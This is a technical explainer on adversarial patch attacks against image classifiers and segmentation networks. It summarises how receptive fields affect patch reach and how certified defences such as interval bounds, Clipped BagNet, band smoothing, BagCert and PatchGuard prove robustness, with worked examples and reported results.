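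The surviving cells were not necessarily safe, because the attack was optimised to change the final prediction, and flipping more cells than that required had no benefit. If the network had taken a vote among its cells instead of averaging them, the attacker would have optimised for the number of flipped cells, and the table might look much worse. The figures also cover all cells together, so they don't show whether the surviving cells were the ones furthest from the patch.

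### Attacks on distant regions

Segmentation networks show more clearly how a patch's influence falls with distance, because each position's scores are themselves an output that an attacker may want to change.

In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) tried to make networks label cars and pedestrians in street scenes as background. They used 150 photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, at 1024×512 pixels, in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area. The attack could alter only background, such as road and buildings, that was at least a set distance from any moving object. It succeeded on an object's pixel if the network gave that pixel the label of the nearest background.

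With no minimum distance, the attack succeeded on about 60% of object pixels in FCN, the simplest network, and on 86% to 90% in the others. Each attack was stopped once it reached 90%, so the results could not go higher. With a minimum distance, the results differed greatly between networks.

| Network | How it gathers context | 50 pixels away | 100 pixels away | 150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
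| FCN | Ordinary convolutions | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Dilated convolutions | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Averages over large regions | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| U-Net | Shrinks the feature maps, then enlarges them | 70% | 60% | 47% |
| PSANet | Links between all positions | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The FCN row shows how far practical influence can fall short of theoretical reach. This FCN was built on ResNet-50, whose receptive field is more than 400 pixels wide, so its cells could in principle depend on pixels about 200 away. Nakka and Salzmann don't give field sizes for their networks, but an alteration 100 pixels from an object was very probably within the receptive fields of many of the object's cells. The attack still achieved nothing, though a better one might have done more.

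Unlike in a usual patch attack, the attacker could alter all of the background beyond the minimum distance, often a large part of the picture, but could change each value by at most half the brightness range. Nakka and Salzmann also tested a fixed rectangle at the centre of the image, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They optimised its content on 100 photographs and tested it on 400 others. When the rectangle covered 2.3% of the image, it changed the labels of 4% of pixels in FCN, 11% in PSPNet, 58% in U-Net and 60% in PSANet. When it covered 9%, it changed 18%, 83%, 90% and 90%, respectively.

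They concluded that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks because they use more context. Their results fit the explanation about context better than the claim about accuracy. U-Net was among the most vulnerable networks but by far the least accurate, scoring 33.7% on the standard measure while the others scored 64% to 73%. DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN but more vulnerable.

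### Attention and a patch in the corner

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, put a 150×150 patch in the lower right corner of photographs of everyday scenes from the ADE20K dataset. The attacker wanted the network to replace each class in the picture with a particular class that wasn't there. They measured success by the mean overlap between the network's output and the attacker's chosen labels, with 100% being a perfect match. In the table, the backbone computes the features and the head turns them into scores for each pixel.

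| Head | Backbone | Attention | Match with the attacker's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | ConvNeXt | None | 5.9% |
| FCN | ResNet-101 | None | 7.0% |
| FPN | PoolFormer | None | 9.6% |
| UPerNet | Swin | Local | 20.8% |
| SeMask | Swin | Local | 29.3% |
| Nonlocal | ResNet-50 | Global | 40.4% |
| Segmenter | ViT | Global | 74.6% |
| UPerNet | DeiT | Global | 79.2% |

Some of these figures differ by a few points elsewhere in the paper, but the gaps between the groups are much larger. Three of the rows use the same head, UPerNet, and among them the match rises from 5.9% with no attention in the backbone to 20.8% with local attention and 79.2% with global attention. How far attention reaches matters more than whether the network is a transformer. The attack largely failed against PoolFormer, which has a transformer's layout but uses pooling instead of attention, and did much better against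 Nonlocal, a convolutional network with global attention added.

Yuan and colleagues also mapped the effective receptive fields of three of the networks. The field was small in the ConvNeXt model, moderate in the SeMask model, and almost as large as the whole image in the Segmenter model. The attack's success increased in the same order. This pattern would not have been predictable from the theoretical receptive fields. ResNet-101's theoretical field is 1,027 pixels wide, so the patch was probably within the theoretical reach of most cells in the FCN model as well.

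The effective field therefore helps predict how well existing attacks will work, but it is not a reliable guide because it depends on where in the network one measures. *VisionHOPE* found a concentrated field partway through DeiT-S, but a network with a DeiT backbone did worst in Yuan and colleagues' test.

The study's closest thing to a controlled experiment changed only the attention inside SegFormer, another transformer. Yuan and colleagues capped the weight that any one position could receive at 0.3, and the match with the attacker's labels fell from 49.3% to 34.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 48.3% to 48.1%. Every position could still receive information from every other, so the theoretical field was the same and only the strength of the connections changed. Randomly dropping half of the attention weights as well reduced the match slightly further, to 33.7%, but a stronger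 set of attacks raised it to 39.1%. This kind of defence makes attacks harder but does not rule any out. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) does obtain certificates for segmentation, by masking parts of the image.

Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers with global attention were more robust than those with local attention when the attacker could alter every pixel slightly. They suggest that a classifier can use other parts of the image when noise corrupts the most informative part, whereas a segmentation network has to get every position right.

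### Later tests, and what they leave mixed together

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* that the damage from a patch stays local in convolutional networks but not in transformers. They trained a separate 200×200 patch against each of seven networks and placed it at the centre of Cityscapes images, covering about 2% of the area. The score of SegFormer, the transformer, fell from 81.2% with a random-noise patch to 44.9% with the optimised one. Five of the six convolutional networks lost between 3 and 13 points, but the sixth, BiSeNetV2, lost more than the transformer, falling from 68.4% to 29.9%.

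That result is hard to explain by a simple division between convolutions and transformers. The score averages over classes, so damage to a small area can lower it a lot if the area contains rare objects, but this applies to all seven networks. Convolutional networks can also have wide receptive fields, as PSPNet does by averaging over large regions.

Shekhar and colleagues also found that a patch trained against one network did almost nothing to the others. *OmniPatch* (2026) has since reported a single patch that works against both convolutional and transformer models, so the earlier failures may be due more to how the patches were trained than to the networks.

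None of these comparisons isolates the size of the receptive field. PSPNet and FCN share a backbone, but PSPNet's extra layers both widen the field and give an attacker a new way to spread large values. Swin and DeiT differ in much more than the range of their attention. Many of the networks came pretrained from different research groups. An optimiser may also find a good patch more easily in one architecture than in another, so a low success rate may partly reflect a weak attack.

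A cleaner test would train one architecture several times with the same data and settings, vary only its kernel sizes or the range of its attention, and measure the damage at each distance from the patch. It would also include a network with a small receptive field, such as BagNet. There the damage must stop at a known distance, so any effect beyond it would reveal a mistake in the code.

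## How does a limit on the number of changed scores become a guarantee?

On a 224×224 image, a 32×32 patch can change at most 36 of BagNet-17's 676 cells. If the network takes a plain average of the cells' scores, this limit alone does not guarantee the prediction, because a few very large scores can outweigh all the others. If "cat" leads "dog" by 5 points in each of the 640 unchanged cells, its total lead there is 3,200 points. An attacker can still give "dog" the higher average by making one cell favour it by 3,201 points, as long as the other 35 cells favour neither class.

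In any one trained network, a logit has a highest possible value because every pixel lies between 0 and 1. But that value is hard to compute, and it can be far above anything that ordinary photographs produce. Xiang and colleagues tested certification without a useful limit. Their defence, PatchGuard, normally removes a suspicious group of cells before adding up the rest. With that step switched off, BagNet-17 classified 95.5% of ImageNette's test images correctly, but their proof could not certify any of them against a 2% patch, even though the receptive field was only 17 pixels wide.

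### A lead of more than 2k

The remedy is to limit how much each cell can contribute, for example by keeping every score between 0 and 1. In any one cell, the true class's score minus a rival's then lies between -1 and 1, so a patch can change that difference by at most 2. A patch that can change k cells can change the total difference by at most 2k, so it cannot overturn a total lead of more than 2k.

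In the simplest case, each cell votes by giving 1 to its top class and 0 to the others. When a vote moves from "cat" to "dog", "cat" loses one and "dog" gains one, which is why k is doubled. With 36 cells at risk, BagNet-17 would need a lead of more than 72 votes. If all 676 votes went to two classes, a result of 375 to 301 would be safe, but at 374 to 302 the attacker could force a tie at 338 each. With 1,000 classes, the votes usually spread out, and the true class can be certified with far fewer than half of them. For example, 150 votes would be enough if no rival had more than 77.

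The same reasoning works for scores between any two limits a and b. Each changed cell can leave a rival ahead by at most b − a. If the true class leads by D points over the cells the patch cannot reach, the prediction is safe when

D > k(b − a).

If only the total lead is known, the cells at risk may have originally contributed another k(b − a) points to it, the most they could. The total lead therefore has to exceed 2k(b − a) for the guarantee to hold.

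Capping a trained network's scores can reduce its accuracy. Xiang and colleagues set BagNet-17's negative logits to zero and capped the rest, without retraining the network.

| Highest logit allowed | Accuracy on ImageNette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 95.5% | 85.2% |
| 50 | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| 15 | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 87.9% | 64.5% |

ResNet-50 lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNette at the lowest cap. Xiang and colleagues explain that in a network with small receptive fields, few cells favour the correct class, and those few need large logits to decide the average. The cap cuts those logits down. A low cap also limits how far an attacker can shift the average, so a designer has to choose between a cap high enough to preserve the uncorrupted cells' large logits and one low enough to limit the corrupted cells, or train the network with the cap in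 place.

### Interval bounds for patches

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, used interval bound propagation to bound how far a patch could push each logit. This method doesn't require capping the scores or counting cells. They also broke earlier defences, including local gradient smoothing, whose accuracy on ImageNet against 42×42 patches fell from 78% to 14% when the attack took the smoothing into account.

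For one patch location, each pixel inside the patch has the range 0 to 1, and each pixel outside has a range of zero width. Let c be the centres of the ranges and d their radii, or half-widths. A layer with weights W and biases b then gives

new centres = Wc + b

new radii = |W|d,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The step that replaces negative values with zero applies to both ends of each range. At the output, the true class is safe if its lowest possible logit is above the highest possible logit of every other class.

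Chiang and colleagues got tighter limits by merging the last layer with the subtraction of the two logits and bounding their difference directly. They repeated the calculation for every patch location and kept the worst result. A 5×5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 locations in a CIFAR-10 image, so each image needed 784 passes through the network.

They also trained the network to keep these ranges narrow, by feeding the worst-case differences into the usual training loss in place of the logits. The ranges started at zero width and widened gradually over the first 121 of 200 rounds. For a small network, training on every location took 45.8 GPU-hours and gave 22.0% certified accuracy. Training on ten random locations per image took 0.8 hours and gave 18.6%. Letting a second network pick the ten most dangerous locations took 3.7 hours and gave 18.8%. Training on fewer locations doesn't weaken the certificates,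 because the final check still covers every location.

With the time saved, Chiang and colleagues trained a larger network, which would have taken almost 15 days to train with all locations. It reached a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3% against 5×5 patches, their best result for that size. The same architecture can reach about 89% clean accuracy, so training for the certificate reduced it by nearly half. For 2×2 patches, clean accuracy was 65.8% and certified accuracy was 51.9%. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

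### Clipped BagNet

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2020 with Clipped BagNet, which imposes a limit instead of computing one. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defence passes each of BagNet's logits u through

tanh(0.05u − 1)

before adding them up. The function tanh is S-shaped, and its values always lie between −1 and 1.

| Logit u | Score after clipping |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.76 |
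| 5 | −0.64 |
| 10 | −0.46 |
| 20 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.999 |

An attacker gains almost nothing by raising a logit from 100 to 1,000. One pass through the network produces all the scores, and the proof requires only arithmetic on them.

Clipped BagNet certifies an image if the true class leads by more than 2k in total score over the cells the patch cannot reach. Scores range from −1 to 1, so b − a = 2 and this is the condition D > k(b − a). If the test used the lead over all cells, that lead would have to exceed 4k, because a patch could change a cell's gap from +2 to −2.

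This clipping is weak because scores in uncorrupted cells span little of the available range. If an uncorrupted cell has a logit of 10 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", "cat" leads by only 0.17 after clipping, while a corrupted cell can put "dog" ahead by almost 2. About 416 such uncorrupted cells would be needed to cancel 36 corrupted ones.

Xiang and colleagues report that Clipped BagNet had a clean accuracy of 94.9% on ImageNette and a certified accuracy of 74.6% with a 1% patch, 60.9% with a 2% patch and 45.9% with a 3% patch. Its certified accuracy was 7.1% on ImageNet with a 2% patch and 9.3% on CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 patch, although its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.2%. They argue that certified accuracy was low partly because ordinary training does not prepare a network for the certificate.

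### Votes from blocks and bands

A defender can also get small receptive fields without changing the network's kernels. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, blanked out all but a small part of the image and ran an ordinary classifier on the result. They repeated this for every possible position of the visible part and counted the votes. Each vote corresponds to a cell whose receptive field is the visible part. The classifier's own receptive field can be any size, because the rest of the image is blanked out.

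The visible part is either a square block or a band that runs the full height of the image. The classifier must distinguish blank pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi gave it six input channels instead of three.

In their notation, m is the side of the patch and s is the width of the visible part, not the total stride. A patch overlaps m + s − 1 of the bands, or (m + s − 1)² of the blocks. This is the formula for the affected window with a stride of 1. Bands and blocks that run off one edge continue on the opposite side, so a patch near the border overlaps as many as a patch in the middle.

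| Dataset and patch | Visible part | Votes | Votes at risk | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | Band 4 pixels wide | 32 | 8 | More than 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | Block of 12×12 pixels | 1,024 | 256 | More than 512 |
| ImageNet, 42×42 | Band 25 pixels wide | 299 | 66 | More than 132 |

A lead of exactly 2k is also enough if the true class would win a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class listed first, so the true class needs one extra vote only against classes listed before it.

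The method grew out of randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and takes the most common answer. An earlier defence by Levine and Feizi kept only a random scatter of pixels in each copy, which works poorly against patches. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four random pixels include at least one from the patch 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block overlaps it only 25% of the time. Against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, the scattered-pixel version certified at most 13.3% of images.

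Using blocks or bands also makes random sampling unnecessary. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from the 784 in a small image of a handwritten digit, so the older defence had to estimate the vote from a sample and allow for sampling error. With bands on CIFAR-10, there are only 32 votes, so the classifier can compute them all. The bracketed "de" in the title refers to this removal of randomness from smoothing. On validation images, counting every band gave 57.4% certified accuracy, while sampling the bands at random gave at most 50.4%.

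Counting votes exactly also allows a band to vote for every class with a probability of at least 0.3, instead of always voting for its top class. This can mean up to three votes or none. The 2k argument still holds, because each class receives either 0 or 1 from each band. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this change raised certified accuracy on validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%. Many bands of a digit image are completely black, and forcing a vote there only adds errors. On CIFAR-10, where every band contains something, the gain was less than one percentage point.

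On CIFAR-10 test images with 5×5 patches, band smoothing reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was almost twice that of interval bounds, and training took 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 15.4. On 1,000 ImageNet images with 42×42 patches, it reached 44.6% clean and 13.9% certified accuracy. On MNIST, however, interval bounds certified more images, 60.4% against 52.4%.

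On CIFAR-10 validation images, the best certified accuracy was almost as high with blocks (56.1%) as with bands (58.1%). But blocks need 1,024 passes per image instead of 32. Levine and Feizi's program took 851 seconds to certify 5,000 images with blocks and 31 seconds with bands.

The number of images a defense can certify depends on more than the share of scores a patch can change. Clipped BagNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests a 17-pixel receptive field, which would let a 5×5 patch reach only about 7% of its cells. The same patch reaches 25% of the bands in band smoothing with 4-pixel bands, yet band smoothing certified six times as many images. Each band the patch doesn't reach still contributes a full vote, whereas Clipped BagNet's tanh leaves most unaffected cells with a small fraction of what a corrupted cell can contribute.

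### Why bands fail against wide patches

A vertical band is exposed to the patch along its entire height, so only the patch's width matters. Against a square patch this works well, but an attacker with the same number of pixels can spread them sideways. On a 32-pixel image with 4-pixel bands:

| Patch, width × height | Pixels | Bands at risk | Lead required by the 2k test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 25 | 8 of 32 | More than 16 |
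| 12×2 | 24 | 15 of 32 | More than 30 |
| 24×1 | 24 | 27 of 32 | More than 54 |
| 1×24 | 24 | 4 of 32 | More than 8 |

With 32 votes, no class can lead by more than 32, so no image can be certified against the 24×1 patch, however good the classifier is. Only images with a nearly unanimous vote can be certified against the 12×2 patch. Knowing which bands the patch touches would not help against the 24×1 patch, because the five bands it misses cannot outvote the 27 it touches. This is why Metzen and Yatsura measured near-zero certified accuracy for band smoothing against both shapes.

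The same line turned upright is easier to certify against than the square. Horizontal bands would instead fail against tall patches. Blocks work better. A 24×1 patch overlaps 384 of the 1,024 blocks of 12×12 pixels, compared with 256 for a 5×5 patch, so certificates are harder to obtain but still possible.

Chiang and colleagues had already tested other shapes on a network trained only with squares. On CIFAR-10, with patches of about 25 pixels, they certified 30.3% of images against a square, 29.0% against a straight line and 25.1% against the worst rectangle. Their interval bounds start from the exact pixels under the patch, so a long shape doesn't get the extra reach that a counting rule would give it.

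The certificates for square patches remain valid, but a real attacker can cut a sticker to any shape. For this reason, Metzen and Yatsura did not count band smoothing as a general defence against patches, even though it is fast and works well on squares.

### Counting only what the patch can reach

The 2k test can fail an image that is actually safe. Xiang and colleagues give an example with a row of eleven votes, where C is correct and W is wrong:

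C C W C C W C C W C C

The row has eight correct votes and three wrong ones, so the lead is 5. If a patch can change three neighbouring votes, the 2k test requires a lead of more than 6, and the image gets no certificate. The test allows for three correct votes turning wrong, which would make the result 5 to 6. But any three neighbours in this row include one vote that is already wrong, so the attacker can turn only two correct votes, and the true class still wins by 6 to 5.

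BagCert, Metzen and Yatsura's defence, uses this observation in its certificate. Its network gives every cell a score of 0 or 1 for each class, so a cell can score 1 for several classes or for none. For each patch location l, the proof constructs the worst case by setting the true class's score to 0 and every other class's score to 1 in R(l), the block of cells that the patch can reach. Scores outside R(l) stay the same.

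Let g be the rule that combines the cells' scores into one total per class. The only requirement on g is that raising a class's score in a cell never lowers that class's total. Metzen and Yatsura's first test, Condition 3.1, requires the true class to have a higher total than every rival in the worst case at every patch location. No real patch can give the true class lower scores, or a rival higher scores, than the worst case does, so passing the test proves that the prediction is safe.

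If g is a plain sum, the test becomes simpler. Let Δ be the true class's score in a cell minus the rival's, so that Δ is 1, 0 or −1. Condition 3.2 is

sum of Δ over the cells outside R(l) > |R(l)|,

for every rival and every location, where |R(l)| is the number of cells in R(l). The proof takes one line. In the worst case, every cell inside R(l) has Δ = −1, so the total lead is the sum outside R(l) minus |R(l)|. If the condition holds, this is above zero and the true class wins.

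Condition 3.3 uses only the size of the largest block, R^max:

sum of Δ over all cells > 2R^max.

This is the 2k test again, and Metzen and Yatsura identify it with the one that Levine and Feizi used. It implies Condition 3.2. The cells inside R(l) can supply at most R^max points of the total lead, so more than R^max points must come from outside, which is enough to outweigh the damage. The reverse is not true. In the example with eleven votes, the total lead of 5 fails the 2k test because it is less than 6, but the lead outside any three neighbours is 4, which satisfies Condition 3.2 because it is more than 3. The two tests differ most when the true class scores low in the cells the patch can reach, because the attacker can then remove little of its score.

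Condition 3.2 needs a separate sum for every location, but a program can compute these sums cheaply with running totals. For the eleven votes, Δ is 1 for each C and −1 for each W, and the running totals are

1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5.

Votes 4 to 6 sum to the sixth running total minus the third, 2 − 1 = 1. The remaining votes sum to 5 − 1 = 4.

A summed-area table does the same for a grid. Each entry holds the sum of Δ over all the cells above and to the left, including its own row and column. To get the sum over a rectangle, the program takes the entry at its bottom right corner, subtracts the entries for everything above the rectangle and everything to its left, and adds back the overlap, which it has subtracted twice. This takes four entries whatever the rectangle's size. On CIFAR-10, a 5×5 patch has 784 locations and the true class has nine rivals, so one image needs 7,056 sums.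 In the network with a 7-pixel field, each sum covers up to 11 × 11 = 121 cells, which the program would otherwise have to add individually.

The shortcut requires R(l) to be a rectangle. For irregular shapes with many possible locations, Condition 3.2 can become too slow. Condition 3.3 is then the practical choice because it makes one comparison per rival class for all locations together.

### Training for the certificate

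BagCert turns logits into scores of 0 or 1 with a step function, which gives 1 for a logit of zero or more and 0 for a negative one. This causes a problem in training, because gradient descent adjusts weights according to how small changes affect the output, and small changes don't affect a step function's output unless the logit is exactly zero.

Metzen and Yatsura computed the scores with the step function but replaced its derivative with that of a smooth curve, the logistic sigmoid. A cell with a logit of −0.2 therefore scores 0, but training uses a slope of about 0.25, as if a small increase in the logit would raise the score. The corrections are strong for cells near the threshold and almost zero for cells far from it.

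They also tried using smooth scores throughout. In five runs with softmax, training was stable but accuracy was lower, which they attribute to softmax forcing the scores in every cell to add up to 1, even where the region is ambiguous. With the sigmoid, one run nearly matched the step function, and the other four fell to chance accuracy.

The training loss comes from Condition 3.3. An ideal loss would be 0 for an image that passes and 1 for an image that fails, but this would tie the network to one patch size. Metzen and Yatsura instead treated every value of R^max from 0 up to some limit R as equally likely. An image whose lead over its strongest rival is L passes whenever R^max is below L/2. For a lead of zero or more, the average loss is therefore

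1 − min(L, 2R)/(2R).

The loss falls steadily as the lead grows and stops falling at 2R, so training gains nothing from widening a lead that is already large enough. In practice, the loss uses the lead divided by the number of cells, and it stops falling when this share reaches a chosen margin M.

Their best CIFAR-10 model has a 7-pixel receptive field and a margin of M = 0.5. With 1,024 cells, training with this margin rewards leads of up to 512, which corresponds to an R of 256 cells, or a 16×16 block. A 10×10 patch can reach exactly 256 cells. Without retraining, the same model gave useful certificates for square patches up to 10×10. On CIFAR-10, smaller margins generally gave higher clean accuracy.

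Training on ImageNet required an extra term in the loss. With so many classes, the scores tended to settle early in training at values that hardly varied from cell to cell. The extra term rewards a high total for the leading class and low totals for the rest.

### Results from 2020 and 2021

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for 5×5 patches and ImageNet results for patches covering about 2% of the image. The Clipped BagNet figures are from Xiang and colleagues, and the figures for the other defences are from the papers that introduced those defences.

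| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 47.8% | 30.3% | Too expensive to run |
| Clipped BagNet | 84.2% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Band smoothing | 83.8% | 57.6% | 13.9% |
| BagCert, Condition 3.3 | 86% | About 57% | 18.9% |
| BagCert, Condition 3.2 | 86% | 60% | 22.9% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. PatchCleanser, which appeared later in 2021, certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch.

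The two BagCert rows describe the same trained networks. Switching from Condition 3.3 to Condition 3.2 changed no weights or clean predictions and took no noticeable extra time. The additional images certified with Condition 3.2 were already safe, but Condition 3.3 was too coarse to prove it.

When BagCert and block smoothing both used Condition 3.3 on CIFAR-10, they offered almost the same trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, even though their networks and training methods were very different. Metzen and Yatsura found this surprising and suspected that both were close to the best that this condition allows. BagCert's advantage over block smoothing on CIFAR-10 therefore came mostly from the better test, which block smoothing could also adopt, and from speed. BagCert certified all 10,000 test images in 39 to 48.5 seconds, depending on the receptive field, compared with 788 seconds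 for block smoothing and 28 for band smoothing. It was faster than block smoothing even though its networks were larger, with 28 to 66 million weights against 11 million, according to the conference slides for *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*.

Even Condition 3.2 assumes that the attacker can set every cell in R(l) to the worst possible values. Metzen and Yatsura tested this assumption by attacking their CIFAR-10 models with 5×5 patches. For each image, they chose the location and the wrong class for which the certificate was weakest, then optimised the patch for 100 steps. The patch usually flipped the cells in the middle of R(l), but those near the edge were much harder to flip. Models with slightly larger receptive fields did better against this attack than their certified accuracy suggested, probably because a larger field leaves more of R(l) near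 the edge.

Metzen and Yatsura suggest using this weak influence in certificates by letting the scores take any value between 0 and 1 and computing interval bounds for the cells in R(l). This would require extra passes through the network, which the simple limits of 0 and 1 avoid.

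## What is gained by knowing that the changed scores lie together?

BagCert's proof checks each patch location separately, but its predictions use every score in the grid, including any that a patch has corrupted. PatchGuard, which Xiang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021, uses location in the prediction as well as the proof. A single patch can change only cells inside one w×w block. If the defence removes that block, it removes every corrupted score, however large, so the scores need no upper cap. The difficulty is finding the right block, because the patch's location is unknown.

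### Removing the strongest block

Xiang and colleagues call their method robust masking. It handles each class separately:

1. Set the class's negative scores to zero.
2. Slide a w×w window over the grid and add up the class's scores at each position.
3. Remove the window with the highest total.
4. Add up the class's remaining scores.

The defence predicts the class with the highest sum. An optional threshold T, between 0 and 1, restricts the third step to windows that contain more than a fraction T of the class's total score. By default T is 0, so the defence removes a window for every class in every image, attacked or not.

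Suppose a patch can change the scores in a 2×2 block of a 4×4 grid. Each entry below gives a cell's "cat" score and then its "dog" score, with negative values set to zero.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Row 2 | 4, 0 | 5, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Row 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row 4 | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 |

"Cat" has 50 points in total and "dog" has 13. The strongest window for "cat" is in the top left corner, with 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 16 points, and removing it leaves 34. The strongest window for "dog" is in the top right corner, with 5 points, and removing it leaves 8. The prediction is "cat", by 34 to 8.

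Now an attacker places a patch that reaches the four cells in the top left corner, and sets "cat" to 0 and "dog" to 100 in each of them. A plain sum would give "dog" 411 points and "cat" 34. Robust masking removes the strongest window for "dog", which is the attacked one, and with it all 400 false points, leaving 11. For "cat", it removes the window in the bottom right corner, which is now the strongest with 14 points, leaving 20. The prediction is still "cat", by 20 to 11, although masking also removed 14 points of genuine evidence for "cat".

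The first step, setting negative scores to zero, is essential because the mask removes only high scores. Without it, the attacker could set "cat" to −100 in each corner cell, and no mask would remove those values. The step lowered BagNet-17's accuracy on ImageNette only from 95.9% to 95.5%.

### Why a rival can't gain

Let t be a rival class's total score outside the attacked window, e the total that the attacker creates inside it, and e′ the total in the window that the defence masks. The rival's final score is t + e − e′. Xiang and colleagues prove a limit on this score by considering the possible positions of the mask. In the example, t is 11 for "dog".

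- **The mask covers the attacked window exactly.** Then e′ = e and the rival ends with t, as "dog" did above.
- **The mask lands somewhere else.** The defence always removes the strongest window, so e′ is at least e and the rival ends with t or less. If the attacker puts only 4 points in the corner cell, the mask goes to the top right window instead, and "dog" ends with 11 + 4 − 5 = 10.
- **The mask covers part of the attacked window.** Again e′ is at least e, so the clean score that the mask removes is at least as large as the false score it misses. Suppose the attacker gives "dog" 1 point in the corner cell and 10 in the cell to its right. The strongest window then covers columns 2 and 3 and holds 12 points, so "dog" ends with 11 + 11 − 12 = 10.
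- **There is no mask, because no window exceeds the threshold.** Then e/(t + e) is at most T, so e is at most tT/(1 − T), and the rival ends with at most t/(1 − T).

A rival class therefore cannot end with a score above t/(1 − T), which equals t when T is 0. The mask covers large false scores, and small ones don't help the attacker.

The attacker can set the true class's scores in the attacked window to zero, and the mask may then remove that class's strongest remaining window. The true class cannot lose more than that, because no mask can remove more clean score than the strongest clean window contains.

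Certifying an image requires checking every window an attacker could change and comparing the lowest score the true class could keep with the highest score any rival could have. The 4×4 grid has nine windows. The two most dangerous are in the top left and bottom right corners, where "cat" keeps at least 20 points and "dog" has at most 11. For the other seven, "cat" keeps at least 22 and "dog" has at most 10, so the image has a certificate. With a 6×6 window, BagNet-17 has 441 positions to check.

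When every cell casts a single vote, the robust masking test is never stricter than BagCert's Condition 3.2. For a patch that can change k votes, Condition 3.2 requires a lead of more than k outside the attacked window. Robust masking requires the lead to exceed only the true class's vote count in its strongest remaining window, which is at most k. In the earlier row of eleven votes, the lead outside any three neighbouring votes has to exceed 2 instead of 3.

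With several patches, the corrupted cells need not lie together. Xiang and colleagues suggest removing each class's k highest scores wherever they are. This gives the same limit on rival classes, but the true class loses its k highest scores instead of its highest-scoring block, so the method certifies fewer images.

### What masking and training each added

PatchGuard's main version uses BagNet-17. These are the results as of 2021:

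| Dataset | Patch area | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| ImageNette | 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| ImageNette | 3% | 94.8% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 84.5% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

Clean accuracy varies with the patch because a larger patch requires a larger mask. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 91.4% of pictures in a smaller dataset of cats and dogs and 83.5% in another of five kinds of flower. Even with a 96×96 patch, which covers 18% of the image and can hide the entire object, the defence certified 50.7% of ImageNette. That patch can affect 14×14 of BagNet-17's cells, or 29% of them.

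Much of the improvement over earlier defences came from training. After training BagNet normally, Xiang and colleagues continued for another 20 passes through the training images, each time removing the 6×6 window with the highest score for the true class. A network does well in this training only if it finds evidence in more than one part of the image. The table shows the effect of this step separately from that of masking, using certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image (2.4% on CIFAR-10).

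| Defence | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 7.1% | 60.9% | 9.3% |
| Robust masking, ordinary training | 13.3% | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| Robust masking, training with masks | 26.0% | 86.7% | 47.3% |

On ImageNet, training with masks added 12.7 percentage points, twice as much as switching from Clipped BagNet to masking did. On ImageNette, masking accounted for nearly all of the gain. Training with masks also slightly raised clean accuracy on all three datasets, for example from 93.9% to 95.0% on ImageNette.

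Xiang and colleagues also added masking to Levine and Feizi's band smoothing. They could not train that network with masks, because its training uses only a few bands of each image at a time. When each band cast one vote, masking raised certified accuracy against a 2% patch on ImageNette from 79.1% to 79.4%. Using each band's class probabilities instead of its vote gave 79.9%. The gain is small because a class that wins nearly every band has close to k votes in its strongest window, so the mask lowers its count almost as much as the voting test would. Robust masking helps most when scores have no cap, as with BagNet's logits, or when the true class's votes are thinly spread.

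The best kind of score depends on how the network was trained. BagNet is trained on averaged logits, and its certified accuracy on ImageNette was 86.7% with logits, compared with 77.9% with probabilities and 74.1% with votes. Band smoothing did worst with logits, at 68.9%.

Later tests also found small gains from masking votes. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, retrained band smoothing on CIFAR-10. Masking raised its certified accuracy from 63.4% to 63.5%, averaged over the two usual patch sizes. It helped with horizontal bands but not with vertical ones.

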